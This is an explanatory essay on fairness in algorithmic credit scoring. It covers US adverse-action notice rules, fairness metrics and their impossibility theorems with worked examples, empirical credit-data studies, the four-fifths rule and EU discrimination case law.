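Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under ECOA and Regulation B, a lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit, the adverse action notice must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score.

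The reasons a lender gives must be the principal ones and relate to factors it actually considered or scored. The official commentary suggests that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant would not see how it relates to creditworthiness, but it need not explain how or why the factor counted against them. If the lender relied on a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the bureau, disclose any credit score it used and explain the applicant's right to dispute errors.

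The commentary describes one way for a lender using a points-based scorecard to choose which reasons to give. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose the applicant has 10 points for length of credit history, against an average of 35, and 20 points for existing debt, against an average of 28. Credit history comes first, with a shortfall of 25 points, and debt second, with a shortfall of 8. A machine learning model may not assign separate points to each factor, so the lender has to estimate each input's contribution. Different estimation methods can rank the same applicant's reasons differently.

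In a 2022 circular, the CFPB stated that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. A 2023 circular added that a lender may not choose the nearest phrase from the sample form in Regulation B if that phrase does not reflect the real reason. If a lender refused an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough.

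The CFPB appears to have kept both circulars when it withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but a lender should not rely on circulars alone. The duty to explain comes from ECOA, Regulation B and the official commentary. The 2026 rule removed the effects test but left this duty in place.

American applicants have some advantages over European ones because they can get reasons whether a person or a machine made the decision, and often receive them without asking. The European explanation should include more about how the system used the applicant's data. Neither explanation shows how the lender treats other groups.

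Notices can still help prove disparate treatment, because a stated reason that conflicts with the lender's own records may be a pretext. But someone whose notice accurately lists their type of phone as a reason would not learn from it that the phone stood in for their sex.

### Experiments on detecting biased models

Experiments suggest that people often miss a proxy even when an explanation shows it to them. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Navita Goyal, Connor Baumler and colleagues asked participants to judge loan applications with help from a model that was biased either directly, through a protected characteristic, or indirectly, through a proxy. Explanations helped participants recognise direct bias but not indirect bias. In both cases, explanations also tended to make participants agree more with the model's biased predictions.

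The researchers then told some participants about the model's bias and the proxy's correlation with the protected characteristic. In the proxy cases, this helped participants recognise the unfairness and make fairer decisions. An explanation given to an individual applicant would not contain this information, because it concerns groups.

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl asked participants to guess people's occupations from short biographies, using an AI system's recommendations. When the explanation highlighted words associated with gender, participants overrode more of the recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes. When it highlighted words that seemed relevant to the job, they accepted incorrect recommendations that fitted those stereotypes. Neither kind of explanation helped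 them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

A dishonest lender could also design a model so that explanation software gives misleading results. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), by Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues, demonstrated this with two popular tools that explain a model by testing it on artificial records. The paper's model detected many of these records and used harmless inputs to score them, but it discriminated against real people. The resulting explanations pointed to the harmless inputs. One demonstration used credit data and a model that discriminated by sex.

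These experiments used deliberately biased models and participants who were not trained examiners. A fair-lending specialist might well spot a proxy that a member of the public would miss, but a specialist would also ask for approval rates by group, which an applicant doesn't have. The evidence supports Edwards and Veale most strongly for models that use proxies and least for models that use a protected characteristic openly.

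### From explanations to better decisions

In their 2018 follow-up, Edwards and Veale ask whether the law should offer a "right to better decisions" instead. They want regulators and organisations to find faults before a system harms anyone, and collective bodies to challenge the faults that remain. They do not propose a single new right that an applicant could enforce.

The GDPR's impact assessments apply before processing begins and do not depend on a complaint. Early drafts of the GDPR expressly required an assessment where processing risked embedding or reinforcing discrimination, but the final text mentions discrimination only in its recitals. Lenders do not have to publish their assessments, so a refused applicant may never see what they checked.

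Certification could fill part of this gap. Under Article 42 of the GDPR, an organisation can choose to have an approved body certify that its processing complies with the regulation. Edwards and Veale suggest standards for how developers design a system, the results it produces or the whole process in which people use it. Standards could differ by sector, so a scheme for credit could require lenders to measure error rates by group. They warn that certifiers depend on fees from the companies they certify and so have little incentive to be strict. TRUSTe, which issued privacy seals, had a long history of overlooking members' serious breaches or punishing them lightly.

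Collective bodies are the most direct answer to hidden disparities. Article 80(1) of the GDPR lets a person authorise a non-profit body to complain or sue on their behalf, but that person must first notice that something is wrong. Article 80(2) allows member states to let such bodies act without anyone's authorisation. In 2018 Edwards and Veale complained that few countries offered workable collective claims. The position has improved because, since June 2023, an EU directive has let approved organisations bring collective actions over GDPR breaches.

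These organisations still need evidence. Edwards and Veale suggest secure facilities where outside experts could examine a model and its data without taking copies away, as researchers already do with sensitive official statistics. They proposed this mainly for public bodies and recognised that private companies would object on intellectual property grounds. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* partly addresses that objection, since a company must now show an authority or court the information it wants to keep from the applicant. The court's reasoning covers what one person may learn about one decision, so a consumer organisation would need another legal basis to obtain a lender's results for all applicants.

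## Statistical measures of fairness and why they conflict

Even with a lender's results for every applicant, a consumer organisation would still have to decide what to compare. Researchers in machine learning have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, according to *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2022). Some of these definitions are mathematically incompatible, so a model that passes one test may have to fail another.

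### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a loan. If everyone received one, 900 in group A and 600 in group B would repay. In both groups, the lender's model approves 90% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 810 | 540 |
| Repayers refused | 90 | 60 |
| Defaulters approved | 30 | 120 |
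| Defaulters refused | 70 | 280 |
| Total approved | 840 | 660 |

A real lender would not know how the refused applicants divide between repayers and defaulters.

The model gives each applicant a score and approves everyone above 629. In both groups, repayers score 700 on average and defaulters 600, and each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 55. Across all 2,000 applicants, the standard deviation is 70. The AUC is 0.90 in each group, so the model ranks applicants equally well in both.

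For each group, the formulas below use the approval rate *a*, the share of repayers approved *t*, the share of defaulters approved *f*, the share of approved applicants who repay *v*, and the average score *m*.

| Measure | Formula | Question | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | *a*(A) = *a*(B) | Does the lender approve the same share of each group? | No: 84% and 66% |
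| Adverse impact ratio (AIR) | *a*(B) ÷ *a*(A) | How high is B's approval rate relative to A's? | 0.79 |
| Marginal effect | *a*(B) − *a*(A) | How many percentage points separate the approval rates? | −18 points |
| Standardised mean difference | [*m*(B) − *m*(A)] ÷ standard deviation | How far apart are the average scores, relative to their spread? | (660 − 690) ÷ 70 = −0.43 |
| Equal opportunity | *t*(A) = *t*(B) | Do repayers in each group have the same chance of approval? | Yes: 90% and 90% |
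| Equalised odds | *t*(A) = *t*(B) and *f*(A) = *f*(B) | Is this true of repayers and also of defaulters? | Yes: 90% and 30% in both |
| Predictive parity | *v*(A) = *v*(B) | Are approved applicants in each group equally likely to repay? | No: 96.4% and 81.8% |
| Calibration | At every score, the same share of A and B repay | Does a given score mean the same risk in both groups? | No: at a score of 629, about 18% of A and 57% of B default |
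| Individual fairness | Difference in two applicants' chances of approval ≤ *d* | Do similar applicants have similar chances? | Depends on *d*, the measure of how different they are |

### Comparing approvals and scores

The AIR and the marginal effect both measure how far a lender is from demographic parity, which some writers call "statistical parity", but a gap can look large on one measure and small on the other. If the approval rates were 8.4% and 6.6%, the AIR would still be 0.79, but the marginal effect would fall from 18 points to less than 2. The AIR also depends on whether the tester compares approvals or refusals. In the example, group B's approval rate is about a fifth lower than group A's, but its refusal rate is more than twice as high, at 34% against 16%.

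Analysts also use "marginal effect" to mean the gap that remains after a regression adjusts for factors such as income. The two figures can differ widely, so a report needs to state which one it gives.

The standardised mean difference does not depend on the cut-off, so it is useful for a score that several lenders will use in different ways. But it can miss an important gap if two groups have the same average score and many more members of one fall just below a lender's cut-off.

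None of these measures depends on whether applicants repay. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections to demographic parity for this reason. A lender could satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Demographic parity would also rule out a model that predicted repayment perfectly, which in the example would approve 90% of group A and 60% of group B.

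The first objection would apply if the lender approved 84% of group B at random. The AIR would be exactly 1, but the lender would refuse 96 people who would have repaid and lend to 336 who would default. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2025) argue in *Differential Validity in Fair Lending* that US fair-lending practice overlooks this kind of harm because it concentrates on the AIR and the standardised mean difference. They say a model has "differential validity" when it predicts repayment less accurately for one group than for another, and they want regulators to test for it separately.

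### Comparing errors and predictions

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds and a weaker version, equal opportunity. Equalised odds requires a lender to approve applicants who would repay at the same rate in each group, and to do the same for applicants who would default. Equal opportunity applies only to those who would repay, so a lender can satisfy it while approving a larger share of defaulters from one group than from the other. Both measures allow overall approval rates to differ between groups if repayment rates differ.

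Predictive parity instead starts from the lender's decision and requires approved loans to default at the same rate in each group. If 3.6% of a lender's loans to group A default and 18.2% of its loans to group B do, the lender has reason to think that approval indicates a different level of risk in each group. Calibration applies the same requirement at every score. A calibrated model can still fail predictive parity, because a larger share of one group's approved applicants may score just above the cut-off.

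Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires a lender to treat similar applicants similarly and does not compare groups. If a lender approves an applicant who scores 630 and refuses one who scores 628, it treats them differently although the model scores them almost the same. Any fixed cut-off does this to some applicants. As with Gillis's outcome tests, someone also has to decide which differences between applicants count, and Hardt and colleagues noted that a suitable measure can be hard to find.

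### Deriving the conflict

Let *r* be a group's base rate, here the share of applicants who would repay. Approved repayers make up *rt* of the group and approved defaulters make up (1 − *r*)*f*. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that an approved applicant repays:

*v* ÷ (1 − *v*) = [*r* ÷ (1 − *r*)] × (*t* ÷ *f*).

In both groups *t* ÷ *f* is 90% ÷ 30%, or 3, so the odds of repayment are three times as high among approved applicants as among all applicants. In group A the odds are 9 to 1 among all applicants and 27 to 1 among those approved, which means that 96.4% of approved applicants repay. In group B the odds are 1.5 to 1 and 4.5 to 1, which means that 81.8% of approved applicants repay. With equal error rates, the two groups can have the same *v* only if they have the same base rate.

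A similar calculation links error rates to approvals. The approval rate is *rt* + (1 − *r*)*f*, so when the error rates match,

*a*(A) − *a*(B) = [*r*(A) − *r*(B)] × (*t* − *f*).

The 18-point gap is the 30-point difference in base rates multiplied by *t* − *f*, which is 60%. The gap disappears if the base rates are equal or if *t* equals *f*, but in the second case the model approves defaulters at the same rate as repayers and is useless to the lender.

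The lender could try to satisfy a different fairness measure by changing the cut-off for group B. The next table shows what happens to the 1,000 applicants in group B if the lender does this and keeps the cut-off for group A at 629.

| What the lender equalises | Cut-off for B | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | AIR | Defaults among approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates (equalised odds) | 629 | 540 (90%) | 120 (30%) | 0.79 | 18.2% |
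| Approval rates (demographic parity) | 583 | 590 (98%) | 250 (62%) | 1.00 | 29.8% |
| Repayment among approved (predictive parity) | 708 | 264 (44%) | 10 (2%) | 0.33 | 3.6% |
| Maximum risk of default (18%) | 683 | 372 (62%) | 26 (7%) | 0.47 | 6.5% |

Group B receives between 274 and 840 loans, depending on the lender's choice. The last row shows the result of using a calibrated model with a single risk limit. This approach refuses 38% of the applicants in group B who would repay and 10% of those in group A, even though many lenders would consider it the obvious meaning of equal treatment.

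It also leaves different default rates, 6.5% against 3.6%, even though the lender applies the same risk limit to everyone. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) explain in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* that a group's default rate is an average over all its borrowers below the limit, and group B has more people close to it. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. A higher default rate in one group therefore does not prove that the lender applied a more lenient standard to it.

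At the shared cut-off of 629 in the first row, a member of group B is more likely to default than to repay, which is bad for the lender and often for the borrower too.

### The two impossibility results

The proofs arose from a dispute about criminal justice. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. ProPublica compared error rates and found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that it satisfied predictive parity, meaning that defendants rated high-risk were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race.

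Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that both could be right. She proved that when groups have different base rates, a tool that satisfies predictive parity at a given cut-off cannot also have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups at that cut-off. Her proof uses the identity above, written for people the tool rates high-risk. In her data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so at least one of the two error rates had to differ between the groups wherever the tool satisfied predictive parity.

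Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone applies a cut-off. In lending terms, where the score is an estimated probability of repayment, they considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** Of the people in each group with a score of 80%, for example, 80% repay.
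- **Balance among repayers.** Repayers have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance among defaulters.** Defaulters have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The argument is short. Let *y* be the average score of repayers and *x* the average score of defaulters. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

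*ry* + (1 − *r*)*x* = *r*, which rearranges to *x* ÷ (1 − *y*) = *r* ÷ (1 − *r*).

The balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same for both groups. The left side of the second equation is then also the same for both, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is a model that gives every repayer 100% and every defaulter 0%, which makes the left side zero divided by zero.

The theorem applies to scores produced by any method, so replacing the model with a loan officer would not avoid it. It does not show that every model is unfair or which condition a lender should give up.

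### When the conflict disappears

The measures can agree when base rates are equal, but they don't always, because a poorly built model can still make more mistakes about one group. When base rates differ, a perfectly accurate model would satisfy calibration and equal error rates but not demographic parity. In the example, perfect prediction would lower the AIR from 0.79 to 0.67, so a lender could improve its model and end up with a worse AIR.

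The conflict also matters less as the base rates get closer. If 880 people in group B would repay instead of 600, the same error rates would give an AIR of 0.99 and default rates of 3.6% and 4.3%. Few people would object to differences that small. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes an experiment on 18 real datasets in which many models came close to satisfying theoretically incompatible measures at the same time.

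Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero, the data must come closer to equal base rates or perfect prediction. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) derives the best available trade-off between fairness and predictive value, and shows that fairness requires a greater loss of predictive value as the difference in base rates grows. With base rates of 90% and 60%, the lender in the example could not resolve the conflict by allowing small gaps.

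Base rates can also change. Whether someone repays depends partly on the interest rate, the size of the loan and what they stand to lose by defaulting. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that when people respond to the rule that classifies them, a decision-maker can sometimes equalise the groups' base rates and satisfy both predictive parity and equal error rates. But if complying is harder for one group, the decision-maker has to give the groups different rewards or penalties to achieve this. For a lender, that could mean offering one group better terms, which brings back the problem of disparate treatment.

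### The cost to lenders: a historical example

Hardt and colleagues estimated what several fairness rules would cost a lender. They used 301,536 credit scores from 2003 for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white consumers. The credit bureau TransUnion produced the scores, and the Federal Reserve published them in summary. The researchers counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months.

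The imagined lender made money on people with a default risk below 18%. It therefore lost about 4.6 times as much on a borrower who defaulted as it earned on one who repaid. The paper calculated the most profitable way to follow each of five rules.

| Rule | How the lender sets its cut-offs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | A separate cut-off for each race, at 18% risk | 100% |
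| Race-blind | One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The same share of repayers qualifies in each race | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | The same shares of repayers and of defaulters qualify | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | The same share of each race qualifies | 69.8% |

Under the race-blind rule, Black borrowers who repaid were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian borrowers who repaid. Demographic parity reversed this. Equalised odds was expensive for the lender because the scores predicted default less accurately for minority groups. To equalise both kinds of error, the lender had to classify everyone as poorly as the group it found hardest to classify, and decide some borderline cases at random.

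Hardt and colleagues regard this cost as an advantage because equal opportunity makes the lender pay for its poor predictions about a group, which gives it a reason to collect better data. The argument is persuasive when the lender could obtain better data, but less so when a group's higher risk comes from lower incomes or insecure work, because a scoring model cannot remove that risk.

The percentages are not a guide to what the rules would cost today, because they are based on scores more than twenty years old and one assumption about profit. They are also based on how often people fell behind on any account, which is far more common than defaulting on a new loan. Every rule in the table except the race-blind one uses the applicant's race.

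Lending more to a group can harm it. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) used the same data and assumed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity led to so many loans that it harmed the group it was meant to help, but equal opportunity did not. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the rules harmed the group.

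Hardt and colleagues also warned that their test could not prove a model fair or unfair, and they constructed two situations to show why. In one, the most accurate score uses race directly, or a substitute such as the language spoken at home. In the other, it uses only wealth, which happens to differ by race. The statistics on race, score and repayment are identical in both, so any test that uses only these three must give the same result. To tell the situations apart, a tester has to examine the inputs and understand why they predict repayment.

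### Recent results from US credit data

In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) show the conflict in practice. They linked credit bureau records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people and tested VantageScore 4.0, a widely used credit score, for both calibration and balance.

The score failed the calibration test in a way that favours Black consumers. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next four years, compared with 47% of white people and 39% of Asian people. If lenders treated everyone with this score alike, they would underestimate the risk of lending to Black borrowers.

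The balance test gave the opposite result. The Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time* found that among 25-year-olds with spotless repayment records before and after they were scored, Black consumers scored over 30 points lower than white consumers on average. Hispanic consumers scored 13 points lower and Asian consumers 10 points higher.

Correcting one fault would make the other worse. Bakker and colleagues calculate that adding the predictive information in race would widen the gap between average Black and white scores from 100 points to about 130. Reliable Black borrowers would then lose even more points because of other people's behavior. An earlier version of *Credit Access in the United States* concluded that addressing both faults requires reducing the differences in delinquency between groups, which corresponds to the theorem's exception for equal base rates.

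Coots and colleagues found a similar pattern at one online lender. They examined 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019 and used a different measure, the lender's annual return. If a lender prices risk accurately, loans to each group should be about equally profitable, and a higher return on one group's loans suggests that the lender is overcharging that group.

The lender earned 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men. Black borrowers and men therefore received relatively favourable prices. The lender withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues built their own model from the same inputs, which underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of women.

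Adding race and gender to the model corrected both errors. It would have lowered Black applicants' approval rate by 3 percentage points and raised women's by 1.5, but US law does not allow a lender to use such a model. The AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, so a lender that checked only overall AUC would hardly have noticed the errors.

Coots and colleagues acknowledge that comparing returns can miss serious discrimination. If a lender refused qualified minority applicants at random and priced its other loans correctly, the comparison would show no disparity. The study also had to estimate borrowers' race and gender, so the true gaps could be larger than reported.

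### Sampling error

Every measure so far treats the percentages as exact. In practice, a tester has a limited number of applicants, and chance affects the result. For approval rates *a*(A) and *a*(B) in groups of *n*(A) and *n*(B) people, the standard error of the gap is

√[*a*(A)(1 − *a*(A)) ÷ *n*(A) + *a*(B)(1 − *a*(B)) ÷ *n*(B)].

The measured gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. Intervals calculated this way contain the true gap about 95% of the time.

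If the lender in the example had received only 50 applications from each group and approved 42 and 33, the approval rates would still be 84% and 66%, and the AIR would still be 0.79.

| | 1,000 applicants per group | 50 applicants per group |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in approval rates | 18 points | 18 points |
| 95% interval for the gap | 14 to 22 points | 1 to 35 points |
| 95% interval for the AIR | 0.75 to 0.83 | 0.62 to 0.99 |

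With 50 applicants per group, the data are consistent with both a severe disparity and almost none. Measures of error are even less certain because they use only part of each group. If 30 of the 50 applicants from group B are repayers and the lender approves 27 of them, the 95% interval for *t*, the approval rate among repayers used in equal opportunity, runs from about 74% to 97%.

A small sample can make an unfair model look fair. Hurlin and colleagues tested credit models on 1,000 German loans, 310 of them to women, using six fairness criteria. The default rate was 35% for women and 28% for men. Most of the models that did not use gender passed all six tests. Hurlin and colleagues explain that this does not contradict the impossibility results, because those theorems concern the true rates, while a significance test only checks whether a sample contains enough evidence of a difference.

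The same experiment showed that whether a model passes can depend on small choices in how it is built. A slightly different search for a decision tree's settings, which a lender could reasonably have used, produced a model that failed nearly all the criteria. Hurlin and colleagues built and tested these models on the same loans because the dataset was too small to split, so the results may not hold for new applicants.

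In very large samples, by contrast, even a small gap can be statistically significant. With 100,000 applicants in each group, the difference between approval rates of 84% and 83.5% is statistically significant, but the AIR is 0.99. Testers need to consider the size of a gap as well as its statistical significance. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) counts a disparity only if it is statistically significant and the AIR is below 0.8. That threshold is the "four-fifths rule" from US employment guidance, and its legal weight in lending has to be assessed separately.

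### Intersectional groups

Testing one characteristic at a time can hide a disparity among people who share two. Suppose each group in the example contains 500 men and 500 women, with these approval rates:

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 94% | 74% | 84% |
| Group B | 56% | 76% | 66% |
| Both groups | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A test by sex shows no disparity, since the lender approves 75% of men and 75% of women. The test by group still gives an AIR of 0.79. Neither test shows that men in group B have an AIR of 0.60 compared with men in group A, or that the lender approves women in group A much less often than men in group A.

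In real data, a pattern that holds overall can also hold within smaller groups, but a lender has to check to know whether it does. When Coots and colleagues divided borrowers by both race and gender, loans to men were less profitable than loans to women within each racial group, as they were overall.

The number of groups grows quickly as a tester adds characteristics. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) divided US mortgage applicants from 2019 into 115 groups, even after dropping any group with less than 0.1% of applicants. If the lenders had treated all 115 groups alike, a tester who accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm for each would expect about six false alarms. Statistical corrections, such as the Benjamini–Hochberg method used in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence when there are many tests, but they also make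 a real disparity in a small group harder to detect.

A lender can enlarge its smallest groups by running its current model on several years of past applications. This works well for approval rates if the mix of applicants has stayed much the same. It helps less with error rates, because the older files have the same gap in repayment records.

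## Why a legal finding of discrimination does not reduce to one measure

A court hearing a claim about a lending model's unequal effects has to answer several questions, and each statistical measure helps with part of one. The court has to settle whom to compare, which practice to examine and whether that practice caused the difference in outcomes. It then has to decide whether the difference is big enough to matter and whether the lender had a good reason for it.

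| Legal element | Nearest measure | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Approval rates for two groups | Who belongs in the pool: everyone who applied, everyone who wanted to, or only those who met the basic conditions |
| Practice challenged | Change in the gap when the analyst removes one rule or input | Whether the law treats the rule, the model or the whole process as the practice |
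| Causation | Gap that remains after a regression holds other factors constant | Whether those factors are themselves results of the practice, or of discrimination elsewhere |
| Size of disparity | AIR, marginal effect or standardised mean difference, with a significance test | How serious the harm is, and how much difference the law tolerates |
| Justification | AUC, calibration and error rates | Whether the lender's aim is legitimate, and whether a less harmful practice would achieve it |

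The choice of comparison group can decide a case. The invented lender with 1,000 applicants approves 480 of 600 people from group A and 220 of 400 from group B, an AIR of 0.69. Suppose 60 applicants from group A and 140 from group B fall below its minimum income. If the tester leaves them out, the approval rates are 89% and 85% and the AIR is 0.95. Suppose also that the lender's website told another 50 people from group A and 200 from group B that they had little chance of approval, so they never applied. If the tester adds them to the original applicants, the rates are 74% and 37% and the AIR is 0.50.

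All three figures describe the same 700 loans. The right one depends on which practice the claimant challenges. A claimant who objects to the minimum income needs a pool that includes the people who fell below it, but might fairly leave them out when challenging a different input.

Causation is also hard to measure. An analyst can remove one rule and recalculate the approval rates, but this fails when rules overlap. If the same 100 people from group B fail both an income rule and an address rule, removing either rule alone changes nothing, so neither appears to cause the gap. A regression that holds income constant attributes to income any part of the gap that arises through income, so it leaves out the disparity at issue when the claimant is challenging the income rule.

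### The four-fifths rule

The best-known attempt to reduce the size of a disparity to one number comes from employment. California used an 80% test in its hiring guidelines in 1972, and four federal agencies adopted it in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. The agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, but not if it is greater.

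Under the guidelines, a difference smaller than the four-fifths rule's threshold can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are too small to be reliable. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) argues that research on algorithmic fairness has confused this rule of thumb with the legal doctrine. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) similarly argues that computer scientists in general model disparate impact as a single idealised formula, although courts have shaped and narrowed the doctrine case by case.

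Passing the four-fifths test gives a lender no defence. The guidelines that contain the test cover employment, and neither Regulation B nor HUD's housing regulation adopted the 80% figure. Even for employers, the rule only describes when agencies will usually take an interest, and courts can find a disparate impact when the ratio is above 80%. A lender with 10,000 applicants in each group that approves 80% of one and 66% of the other passes with an adverse impact ratio (AIR) of 0.83, although it would approve 1,400 more people from the second group at the first group's rate. A lender that approves 15 of 20 people from one group and 11 of 20 from the other fails with an AIR of 0.73, although a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

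An acceptable overall ratio also doesn't excuse a harmful step in the process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency required candidates for promotion to pass a written test. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of white candidates. The agency then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that this "bottom line" was no defence against claims by Black employees who had failed the test. A lender that uses a second model to approve some of the applicants its first model refused could face the same argument under the Fair Housing Act.

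The adverse impact ratio (AIR) also does not measure differences in price or show whether disparate treatment occurred. A lender could approve every group at the same rate and still charge one group more, and an applicant refused because of race has a claim whatever the lender's AIR.

The guidelines may not last. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called them unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), arguing that they push employers to balance their results by race. The office's opinions guide federal agencies but do not bind courts. The next month, the federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to the guidelines from its hiring rules.

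The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, has moved to rescind its part of them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, that would let other agencies keep their own interpretations. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law-firm note, reported that former leaders of the commission thought the Justice Department's opinion created a risk for employers. A lender that uses 0.80 as its internal limit may soon be relying on a number that the EEOC has withdrawn.

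### How European courts judge disadvantage

European law has never had a four-fifths rule. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, reviewed the case law of the EU's Court of Justice and some national courts and found no fixed threshold, no standard comparison group and no required form of evidence. The directives are deliberately general, and judges fill in the details according to the facts of each case. The paper calls this approach "contextual equality".

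The Court usually describes the necessary disparity in words, such as "considerably more" women than men. When it has relied on numbers, they have often been very high. For example, it found a presumption of sex discrimination in cases where women made up 87% to 89% of the part-time workers a rule disadvantaged. In *Nolte* (1995), the Court's adviser thought 60% would probably be too low.

The *Seymour-Smith* litigation shows that such figures do not decide a case by themselves. Two women challenged a British rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. About 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89, which would have passed the American four-fifths test. In 1999 the Court of Justice thought this difference looked too small, but it added that a lesser disparity could count if it was persistent and relatively constant over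 a long period. It left the final decision to the British courts. In 2000 a majority of the House of Lords held that the disparity had lasted long enough to count, but found the rule justified.

The group that the statistics should cover depends on whom the rule covers. The Court of Justice rejected figures for part-time workers in Berlin because the rule applied to all of Germany, but accepted figures for Bavaria when a rule covered only Bavarian civil servants. A lender that runs one model in six countries could argue for either national or combined figures, and would probably prefer whichever showed the smaller gap.

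Some findings of discrimination need no statistics. In *Schnorbus* (2000), a German state gave priority for legal training to people who had completed compulsory military service. Only men had to serve, so the Court could see from the rule itself that it disadvantaged women. In other cases, statistics that a tester would consider important do not establish discrimination. In *Parris* (2016), the Court held that a rule that does not discriminate by age or sexual orientation separately cannot discriminate by the two combined. A lender might therefore find that its model works badly for older women, but an EU claim could still fail unless there was also a disadvantage by age or sex alone.

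Wachter and colleagues conclude that software cannot decide whether a model is discriminatory under EU law, because the decision involves political choices that belong to judges and legislators. They also acknowledge that the traditional approach works badly for algorithms. Judges could rely on common sense about part-time work because everyone knew that most part-time workers were women. Nobody has similar intuitions about a combination of phone type and time of day, and an applicant may never notice the disadvantage.

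A lender has to decide whether to launch a model before any court has looked at it. Although the law sets no threshold, the lender can choose a gap at which it will investigate. Wachter and colleagues want systems to produce statistics that work as an early warning. Their argument allows a number to prompt an inquiry, as long as it isn't treated as settling whether the model discriminates.

### Conditional demographic disparity

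They recommend a statistic called conditional demographic disparity (CDD). Among applicants who are alike in some relevant respect, it compares the protected group's share of those refused (*D*) with its share of those approved (*A*). There is a disparity when *D* is greater than *A*. The analyst calculates *D* and *A* separately at each level of a chosen factor, such as income, and then averages the results, weighting each level by its number of applicants.

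Suppose a lender receives 2,000 applications, half from each group.

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | B's share of approved (*A*) | B's share of refused (*D*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 720 of 800 (90%) | 170 of 200 (85%) | 19.1% | 27.3% |
| Lower income | 100 of 200 (50%) | 360 of 800 (45%) | 78.3% | 81.5% |
| All applicants | 820 of 1,000 (82%) | 530 of 1,000 (53%) | 39.3% | 72.3% |
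| Average of the two income bands | | | 48.7% | 54.4% |

The disparity is 33 points (72.3% versus 39.3%) without conditioning, and less than 6 points after conditioning on income. Most of the disparity therefore comes from the groups' different incomes. A court can then ask whether the lender was entitled to rely on income and what explains the remaining disparity.

The method comes from a study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. In the six-department data that Wachter and colleagues use, women made up 46% of those rejected and 32% of those admitted. After conditioning on department, the figures were 40% and 42%, a slight difference in women's favour.

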